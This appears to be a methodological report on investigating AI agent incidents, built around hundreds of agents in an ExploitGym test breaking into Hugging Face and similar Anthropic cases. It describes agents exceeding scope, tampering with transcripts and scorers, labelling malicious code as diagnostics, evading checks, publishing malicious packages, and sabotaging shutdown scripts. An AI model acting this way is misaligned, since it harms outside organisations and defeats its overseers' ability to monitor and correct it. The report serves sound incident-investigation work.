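| Main evidence | Logs from the rented sandbox and its own servers | Internal logs, preserved files and transcripts | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Period | 9 July, 02:28, to 13 July, 14:14 | 20 April to 20 July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Measure of scale | About 17,600 actions | Code run on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers | More than 70,000 messages and files |
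| Description of the attacker | One agent using several OpenAI models | Agents on two models, mainly the internal one | About 700 agents, about 95% on the internal model |

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree closely on the times of the main events in July:

| Event | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run their own code in the rented sandbox | Morning of the 9th | 9th, 08:30 |
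| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10th, about 09:40 | 10th, 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server discloses internal data | 11th, about 04:40 | 11th, 04:38 |
| An agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11th, about 16:00 | 11th, 16:07 |
| Agents gain administrator access to the package service | 13th | 13th, 08:46 |

Hugging Face's figures fit this sequence. It reports about two and a half days of activity inside its infrastructure, and 2.4 days passed between the first disclosure in OpenAI's table and the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The daily totals from noze peak at 7,677 actions on 11 July, the same day the agents' messages peaked.

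The agreement among the three accounts is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Hugging Face already knew from OpenAI's announcement whose models were involved when it published its timeline. Wijk and colleagues relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack. OpenAI's report drew partly on the work of Wijk and colleagues, who did not see the report before publication.

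Some evidence came from a fourth party, JFrog, the software company that makes the package service. It released a repaired version in July, and Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. This supports OpenAI's account of how the agents got out, although JFrog learned of the flaws from OpenAI.

The accounts also differ in ways that matter:

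*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's description of the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", but the transcripts show hundreds of agents with separate tasks. The accounts probably differ because Hugging Face saw the attack from outside, where many agents working through one rented sandbox could look like a single intruder. A defender who believed there was one agent might expect the attack to end when that agent stopped.

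Wijk and colleagues report that the agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. The agent referred to "multiple accounts" in its reasoning, which fits either number. OpenAI's figure is more likely to be complete because its staff could check the credentials themselves, but only Hugging Face could confirm how many worked.

OpenAI dates the first message on the new message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put it at about 23:00. They also report that the board's founder learned how to create folders in the package service about seven hours before it used a folder name as a message, so OpenAI may have counted an early test folder as the first message.

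OpenAI told the outside investigators that switching to a fresh copy of the package service on 6 July had erased the messages on an older board. But OpenAI's report says that staff preserved the old system's storage before the switch, and it gives times to the minute for messages from May and June. Both statements could be true if the messages disappeared from the working system but survived in a saved copy, in which case someone could still check what happened in the days before the switch.

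**The end of the attack.** At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that an analysis agent had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know which, and OpenAI's table of key events doesn't list the stoppage. Wijk and colleagues describe the attack as winding down from then on. But by OpenAI's account, some of the most serious steps were still to come. Agents joined Hugging Face's private network at 22:59 that evening and downloaded its source code two hours later. The number of messages is therefore a poor guide to the damage agents were doing.

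Only Hugging Face could say which customers' data the attack had exposed, and only OpenAI could say what its staff had noticed before July. METR and Redwood contributed an outside reading of records that OpenAI also had.

Hugging Face's account also changed as it learned more. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks its first notice was suitably cautious given the evidence it had then. He also warns that a limited finding, such as that no unauthorised package was shipped, does not mean nobody had the access to change one. OpenAI's report supports this warning. Hugging Face said on 16 July that its published software was clean. OpenAI later reported that an agent had modified a private code repository and triggered an automatic process there, although the change never reached a released product.

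### Why investigators used analysis agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read all 1,300. The investigators had six days, so they used analysis agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol. These agents often directed other agents.

Hugging Face did the same with its log of the attack, and estimates that the agents did in hours what would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM‑5.2, a freely downloadable model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they have an incident.

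The search for tampering with transcripts was one of 12 that Wijk and colleagues ran over the full set. Each search, which they call a classifier sweep, used the same method to look for one kind of behaviour. An analysis agent wrote up each sweep after reading the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others.

| Sweep | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part |
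| Communication outside the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Attempts, but no success seen |
| Other targets on the way to Hugging Face | No major ones apart from OpenAI, on a quick reading |
| Large joint projects | Investigators read little of the analysis |
| Team structures | Investigators read little of the analysis |
| Helping other agents without benefit to their own task | Many examples |
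| Deceiving humans | Some, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious code |
| Evading security checks | Investigators read little of the final analysis and used examples from an earlier sweep |
| Tampering with transcripts | At least 96 agents succeeded |
| Manipulating their own chain of thought | None found |
| Alerting humans | Three to six agents considered it and none did it |

Using agents to analyze the transcripts moved the bottleneck to reading the agents' reports. For three of the 12 sweeps, the investigators did not have time to take in much of the analysis. The agents had produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always present the important findings first.

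### Errors by the analysis agents

The investigators caught several errors, some only after a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for anything interesting produced many claims that did not hold up, but it also found real examples of conflict between agents. A classifier that sorted messages by topic could not reliably separate tampering with transcripts from tampering with the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

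Errors of judgement were harder to catch than errors of fact. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, which it labelled a temporary diagnostic. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review it, that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Both analysis agents understated the problem, so a second review by the same model gave little protection against this kind of error.

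GPT‑5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. The attacking agents that ran on it had knowingly worked with others on things their developer did not want. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model lied in its analysis. They were especially worried that reading the transcripts might make it more likely to side with the agents in them. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have noticed if there were any.

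A model from a different developer would reduce this risk. OpenAI could have run an open model such as GLM‑5.2 on its own computers, without sending the transcripts outside the company. Investigators could also give the same transcripts to two unrelated models and read the passages where the results differ. Neither measure would remove weaknesses that the models share, such as a tendency to accept an explanation because it is well written.

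It also helps to ask analysis agents for claims that a person can check quickly. An investigator can check in a minute whether a certain tool call posted a certain message, but may have to read most of the transcript to judge whether an agent "was mainly curious".

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they are less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident. But they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. The realistic alternative was to read a small sample by hand, which would have given better descriptions of individual agents but no reliable account of how hundreds of them worked together.

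### Tests of automated fault-finding

Earlier models often failed to find the point at which an agent went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

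TRAIL, a benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues (2025), contains 148 transcripts in which people marked 841 errors. A model has to find the errors and classify them by type. The best model then available, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Models have improved greatly since then, so an investigator cannot use these scores to judge how accurate an analysis agent is now. The analysis agent that traced messages in the July investigation did much better, but it had an easier kind of task because it knew the text it was looking for. An agent searching for the decisive error in a failed run has to work out what would count as one.

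### Correcting a classifier's count

Even a fairly accurate classifier can give a misleading count. In an invented example, investigators have 1,300 transcripts, and agents tampered with something in 65 of them, or 5%. The investigators' classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of the transcripts with tampering. Its specificity is 97%, so it wrongly flags 3% of the transcripts without tampering.

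| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| No tampering | 37 | 1,198 | 1,235 |
| Total | 89 | 1,211 | 1,300 |

The classifier flags 89 transcripts, but only 52 of them (58%) are real cases, and it misses another 13. An investigator who relied on the number of flagged transcripts would report a rate of 6.8%, when the true rate is 5%.

If the investigators knew the classifier's error rates, they could correct the count with a formula. Let q be the share of transcripts flagged, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The estimated true share is

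p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0685 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05, which is correct. But small mistakes in the error rates can change the result a lot. If the investigators believed the specificity was 95% rather than 97%, they would estimate only 32 cases from the same 89 flags.

Reading some of the transcripts by hand is safer. The investigators would first read the flagged passages in all 89 transcripts, then read a random sample of the 1,211 transcripts that the classifier had passed. Suppose they confirm 52 cases among the flagged transcripts and find two more in a sample of 200. That rate suggests the classifier missed about 12 cases, for a total of about 64.

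Because the investigators found only two missed cases in the sample of 200, the total is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 54 to 95. If they read 600 transcripts and found six missed cases, the interval would narrow to about 58 to 78. They would never find the missed cases by checking only the flagged transcripts.

Whether the raw count is too high or too low depends on how common the behaviour is. If only 1% of the transcripts contained tampering, this classifier would flag about 49, of which about 10 would be real. If more than about 13% contained it, the classifier would miss more cases than it wrongly added, so the raw count would be too low. With these invented error rates, a count of 700 in 1,300 would mean a true figure of about 860.

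Wijk and colleagues did not publish error rates for their sweeps, so nobody can correct their counts in this way. False positives were common in some searches. For instance, a text search for messages that agents had set up to report on the scorer found 351, and the investigators expect most were false positives.

### Searching old logs for missed incidents

An incident gives other developers a reason to search their own records for something similar. Anthropic did this in July 2026, searching 141,006 test sessions and finding break-ins at three companies. Such searches are difficult because very few sessions may be relevant. If each break-in had involved a single session, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would have had only about a 20% chance of including any of them.

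When the records allow it, a mechanical filter is a better start than a classifier. For example, a session that was supposed to have no internet access should show no traffic to outside addresses, so investigators can begin with any that do. A classifier would have to read everything, and the one in the invented example would produce about 4,230 false alarms and have only about a 51% chance of flagging all three real cases.

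No classifier would have helped find the fourth break-in, because it happened in sessions that Anthropic had at first overlooked. To avoid missing sessions, a developer needs a list of them from a source other than the archive it is searching, such as records of the computing time each test used.

OpenAI also found activity in its older records that Hugging Face's timeline does not cover. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there, and set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service to reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

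OpenAI's staff had seen other signs at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to agents scanning the internal network. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

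## Finding out why the system did it

A timeline can show that an agent ran a command on a Hugging Face server without showing why. "Why" can refer to the reasons the agent stated, the conditions that led it to act, or the training that made the model likely to act that way under those conditions. An investigator may establish one of these without learning much about the others.

One agent in the July attack, quoted by Wijk and colleagues, wrote in its chain of thought, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." It then carried on. The agent's stated reason was that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same, but the statement doesn't show that either condition affected what it did. Only a replay with one of the conditions removed could show that. The statement also doesn't explain how training had produced a model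 that carries on under these conditions.

| Meaning of "why" | Question about the July attack | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | What did the agents write that they hoped to find? | Chains of thought and messages |
| Conditions | Would they have attacked if their tasks had been solvable? | Replays with one condition changed |
| Training | What made the model willing to go beyond its task? | Training records, and models trained without the suspected part |

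The right repair depends on why the system did it. Removing impossible tasks from a test may prevent another attack during that test. But if training has made a model willing to break into other systems whenever it gets stuck, it may do so again on the next task it can't solve.

### The chain of thought as testimony

An investigator can treat a chain of thought like a witness's statement. The model writes it at the time of the act, which is an advantage over most human testimony, but the chain of thought may leave out what drove the decision.

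Researchers measure such omissions with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives their result as less than 20%. Rates that low were common for particular kinds of hint, but both models' averages were higher.

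Chen and colleagues also trained models in six environments where a planted clue led to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the clue more than 99% of the time. But in five of the six environments, they mentioned it in their reasoning in less than 2% of cases, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly all the cheating.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem as a shortcut in which information passes from the prompt to the answer without appearing in the reasoning. It calls a chain of thought complete if it captures everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. A chain of thought can look convincing and agree with the answer even though the model didn't need it to produce that answer.

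Researchers can test whether a step of the reasoning was necessary by deleting it and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. An unnecessary step may still be true, because the model may have made the same point twice or already known the answer.

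These results don't transfer directly to an agent that works for days. A model can pick option B without writing out its reasoning, but it would struggle to plan an intrusion that way. METR found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a model had to reason at length to use a hint, its chain of thought almost always revealed that it had used it. But an agent can write out a complicated plan in full and still leave out a simple motive for it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability", because a model whose reasoning appears faithful can still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

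A model's statements are therefore better evidence than its omissions. If an agent writes that an action is out of scope, it had that information when it acted. But an investigator can't conclude from an omission that the information had no effect on what the agent did.

The July chains of thought may be more candid than most, since the agents falsified tool results but apparently not their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so its models had little reason to learn to hide anything there.

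### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them is based on both this testimony and the agents' actions.

In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Within an hour of the message board's creation, an agent suggested that they could calculate the flags from public information, and another later confirmed this by extracting a real one. Wijk and colleagues say the agents had a universal cheat within four hours, so they had little need to steal flags from Hugging Face when they attacked it more than two days later.

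The agents didn't submit the calculated flags straight away, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Much of what the agents did later came from this false belief. An investigator who knew only how the test actually worked would have had trouble guessing that.

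Most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack was about getting around the imagined check. Agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their transcripts, and interfere with the grading. Some set "trip-wires", scripts that would report to the board when the scorer read the flag file. One trip-wire revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer. Setting a trip-wire is stronger evidence of an agent's interest than a statement would be, because the agent risked failing its own task for a report that would arrive after it had stopped running.

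To find out why agents joined the attack itself, the investigators had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason detected for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
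| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to show which motive was the main one. When the analysis agent had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. These categories still overlap, because an agent might want records of earlier runs either to copy an answer or to see how the scorer had treated them. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely. The sampled agents had also joined an attack already under way, and their reasons may have differed from those of the agents that started it.

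At least one of the investigators had expected a different conclusion. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the agents were after answer keys. She also told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. There is good evidence that interest in the scorer was widespread and that stealing flags can't explain most of the effort. The evidence for the exact split between motives is much weaker. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them, and some just hoped to find something useful to share.

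### Inferring intent from anecdotes

In one transcript, other agents pressed an agent to take part in an experiment that would probably end its chances of passing. The agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group and decided to "honor" its commitment. Wijk and colleagues call this kind of behaviour peer altruism.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) warns against reading too much into such material. The paper comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. It compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In one anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some observers thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace's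 team later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs followed prompts from his teachers.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar faults. It relies too much on striking examples, attributes human traits too readily and often lacks a clear theory of what it is testing. They recommend stating hypotheses and comparing the behaviour with a control condition.

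In the July case, an agent that accepted a "sacrifice" might have been trying to help other agents. Or it might have treated a firmly worded message as an instruction, or concluded that its own run was already worthless. As a control, investigators could send agents the same request with the benefit to others removed. If just as many accepted, concern for other agents would be a poor explanation.

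The criticism has less force when investigators are establishing what happened. One genuine record of a break-in is enough to show that it took place, however unusual it was. But an anecdote is weak evidence for a motive or for a claim that the behaviour is common.

### Replay and controlled changes

Investigators can test the effect of a condition without relying on the model's account of itself:

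1. They restore the model, its instructions and its tools as closely as they can.
2. They run it many times without changes and count how often the behaviour occurs.
3. They alter one condition, such as whether the task is solvable, and run it as many times again.
4. They compare the two rates.

Investigators can start each run from the beginning or from a chosen point in the original transcript. Starting partway through, known as resampling, takes less compute and keeps the context of the decision. It also keeps any earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage the system to misbehave again.

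A small number of replays can miss a behaviour, just as a search of too few transcripts can. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 replays, but about 100 of 10,000 agents would show it.

Measuring the effect of a condition can take thousands of runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of replays needed in each condition is roughly

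n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rate before the change | Rate after it | Replays needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | About 12 |
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |

Finding the cause is harder when agents influence each other, because they don't count as independent trials. To test whether the July message board caused the attack, investigators would have to rerun the whole group of agents several times with the board and several times without it. OpenAI had made the main model inaccessible, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't replay even one of its agents.

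### The dispute over shutdown

A 2025 dispute shows how a controlled change can alter the explanation of a behaviour that nobody denies. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could prevent this by editing the shutdown script.

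In Palisade's first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same setting in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that the model was trying to finish its assigned problems. The instructions asked it to complete the problems and to allow a shutdown, without ranking the two. When the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown came first, even if problems remained unsolved, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did o3 and o4-mini.

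Palisade replied that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Clearer and stronger instructions affected how often models interfered with shutdown, but some still did so in up to 97% of trials when explicitly told not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

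The DeepMind result is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused much of the behaviour in the models it covered. Palisade's larger study shows that this explanation doesn't hold for every model and prompt. Neither result establishes a drive for self-preservation, since a model that puts its task above all other instructions would also disable the script. It is more useful for an investigator to describe the act first, as "edited the shutdown script", and treat "resisted shutdown to survive" as a hypothesis to test.

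### Anthropic's revised account of its incidents

Anthropic had to correct its own explanation of this kind. Its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

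In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The assessment also covers a fourth incident in much less depth.

In the most serious of the cases, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed each tool result from the transcript, without its context, to separate copies of the same model, and they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. The original run had clearly labelled only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed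 the issue for the other 27%. Because the copies had to answer a direct question, the comparison somewhat exaggerates the original run's bias towards seeing a simulation.

Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of its answers, but the share later fell close to zero. The answers also depended on who was supposedly reading them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was a private note, and in 13% otherwise. A model's later explanation is therefore no more reliable than its original reasoning.

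The controlled changes gave clearer results, both for Mythos 5 and for an internal research model that had broken into several third-party systems.

| Model | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added clues that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted outside its sandbox in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | Added an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
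| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted scope just before the next action | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Research model | No change, starting where it had recognised a real company | It backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of runs |
| Research model | Company details altered to look fictitious | It never backed off |
| Research model | Its reasoning began with a statement that the environment was real | It always backed off |

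The first row is the strongest reason to doubt the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. The reminders suggest another influence, which Anthropic calls momentum, because the model became harder to stop after it had acted for a few more turns.

The 5.5% rate from replay also suggests that it was lucky that the research model recognised a real company and stopped in the original run. The transcript alone makes this look like a safeguard that worked. If each further ten actions had given an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

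Inserting text into a model's reasoning can affect its behavior regardless of what the text says. The research model backed off in 14% of runs when its reasoning began with a neutral statement, compared with 5.5% when nothing was added. The 100% in the last row is therefore better compared with the 14%, though the difference is still large.

The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed it had permission, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. So similar break-ins, in exercises built by the same outside partner, had different explanations. A clear warning that the internet was real would have addressed Mythos 5's stated reason but not Opus 4.7's.

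Anthropic also looked inside the models with tools that translate their internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, one tool produced a description of the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. An independent check matters more for the assessment as a whole, because Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied heavily on AI graders to classify the answers. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, and METR will be able to test the company's conclusions in its investigation of all four incidents.

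Taking a model's testimony at face value can also weaken monitoring. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads chains of thought after a run ends. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

### Tracing the behaviour to training

Even a well-tested account of the conditions doesn't explain why one model attacks where another stops. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The scenario was the same, so the difference must come from the models. But the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the 30% may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

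According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to ask whether particular training runs reinforced a behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned repairs would remove the cause. Besides running the models themselves, they would need to:

- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the incidents took place;
- interview the developer's staff;
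- run AI classifiers over the training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For a deeper investigation, METR also proposes ablations, in which the developer trains a model without part of the data and compares its behaviour with the original's. This can give strong evidence of a cause, but retraining a large model is expensive, and a smaller substitute may not behave the same way. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

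The Institute for Security and Technology noted beforehand, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, that the review, which involved six days at OpenAI, would be brief and would not be a comprehensive search for root causes. The table compares what the two published investigations covered.

| Question | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Anthropic on its own models |
|---|---|---|
| What reasons did the agents state? | Covered | Covered |
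| Which conditions mattered? | Described from records, without replays of the main model | Tested with replays and controlled changes |
| Was it part of a broader pattern? | Out of scope | A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope | Partly tested in simulated scenarios |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Out of scope | Examined, but no single cause found |

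Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on. It took this as a sign that the training environments were not directly rewarding the behaviour. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is evidence that the remedy works, but it doesn't identify the cause, because extra training can suppress a tendency wherever it came from.

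One of OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the company's agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the message board. Investigators could test this hypothesis with an ablation, in which they remove that training from a comparable model and give its agents the same board.

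## Running an adversarial review

People often stop checking an explanation once it sounds plausible. In an adversarial review, someone's job is to keep checking, by testing the system or by looking for faults in the written account.

### Red-teaming the system after an incident

Before a release, red-teamers look for anything harmful that a model can be made to do. After an incident they have a narrower task, because people already disagree about something specific, such as whether an agent would have acted without instructions. They can proceed as follows:

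1. They write down the disputed claim, and the result that would count against it, before running anything.
2. They define the behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it occurred.
3. They start with the conditions of the incident, as far as anyone can restore them, and vary them in search of conditions that produce the behaviour.
4. They record every attempt, including failures, with the model version, instructions, tools and number of runs.
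5. They repeat the most productive conditions with new runs.
6. They report how far those conditions are from the real ones.

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to police can serve as an example. Suppose the transcript showed a user asking only for a summary of the case, and the developer claimed that the model never submits a form unless told to. The test results in this table are invented.

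| Conditions | Runs | Form submitted | Difference from the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a summary of the case | 400 | 0 | None known |
| User asks whether the form works | 200 | 31 | The user mentions the form |
| User asks for summaries of ten cases in one session | 200 | 3 | The task is longer |
| System prompt tells the agent to complete every form it finds | 200 | 118 | The real system prompt had no such instruction |

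The last row, though the most striking, has no bearing on the claim, because the testers had told the model to submit forms. The three cases in the third row contradict the claim, although the task was longer than the real one. The 400 failures in the first row suggest that the model submits a form in fewer than about 0.75% of runs like the real one. The incident could still have happened, because a popular model is run so often that even very rare behaviour will sometimes occur.

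Testers who search through many conditions will also get some results by luck. Suppose a model shows the behaviour in 5% of runs whatever the testers do, and they try 30 sets of conditions with 20 runs each. For any one set, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least four times is 1.59%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 30 sets is

1 − (1 − 0.0159)³⁰ ≈ 0.38

Testers who published only their best set would have a 38% chance of reporting at least four times the true rate of 5%. New runs under the same conditions would probably bring the estimate back towards the true rate.

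### What a success or a failure proves

What a result proves depends on the claim in dispute.

| Disputed claim | If the behaviour appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do this | The claim is false | The claim gains support, depending on how hard the testers tried |
| The model does this only under a certain condition | The claim is false if that condition was absent | The claim gains support if adding the condition then produces the behaviour |
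| The model rarely does this | One case settles nothing; testers need a rate across ordinary situations | Testers can set an upper limit for the situations they tried |
| This model did it on that day | The model remains a possible source | The model is a less likely source, if the test closely matched the real conditions |

It can be hard to judge how closely a test matches reality. After its own incidents, Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of them and of the attack on Hugging Face. Its replica of the Mythos 5 incident produced the 80% rate of severely harmful actions. In the replica, the only solution lies outside a stated scope, whereas the original prompt had not specified which systems the model could attack. That difference might lower the rate, but the replica is also a simulation, which might raise it. The 80% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would attack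 real systems.

When testers fail to produce the behaviour, their result also applies only to the conditions they thought to test. Anthropic found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its testing before release. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four advanced models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cautions that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

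### Reviewing the findings

Red-teaming the system can't show whether an incident report omits something or claims more than its evidence supports. For that, reviewers who did not write the report need to attack the text:

1. The investigators give the reviewers the draft, the underlying data and a list of anything they are holding back.
2. The reviewers break the draft into separate claims and mark those on which the conclusion depends.
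3. For each main finding, they write down the strongest rival explanation and the evidence that would distinguish the two.
4. They rerun the key analyses from the original records, preferably without seeing the first results.
5. They grade each objection by whether it would change the conclusion, and the investigators reply.
6. Both sides publish whatever they still disagree about.

An obvious target for an adversarial review of the Hugging Face incident would be the finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. The strongest rival explanation is that they mainly wanted solutions. The finding depends partly on an analysis in which an AI assigned a main motive to each of 100 agents. To test the finding, a second team could classify the same transcripts without seeing the AI's labels.

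Suppose the second team arrived at the same split, with 60% for the scorer, 30% for solutions or other agents' runs and 10% for other motives, and agreed with the first analysis on 75 of the 100 agents. That sounds reassuring, but two teams assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 46%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.75 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.54

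A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.54 would suggest that the categories were too vague to support an exact split, even though both teams had produced the same percentages.

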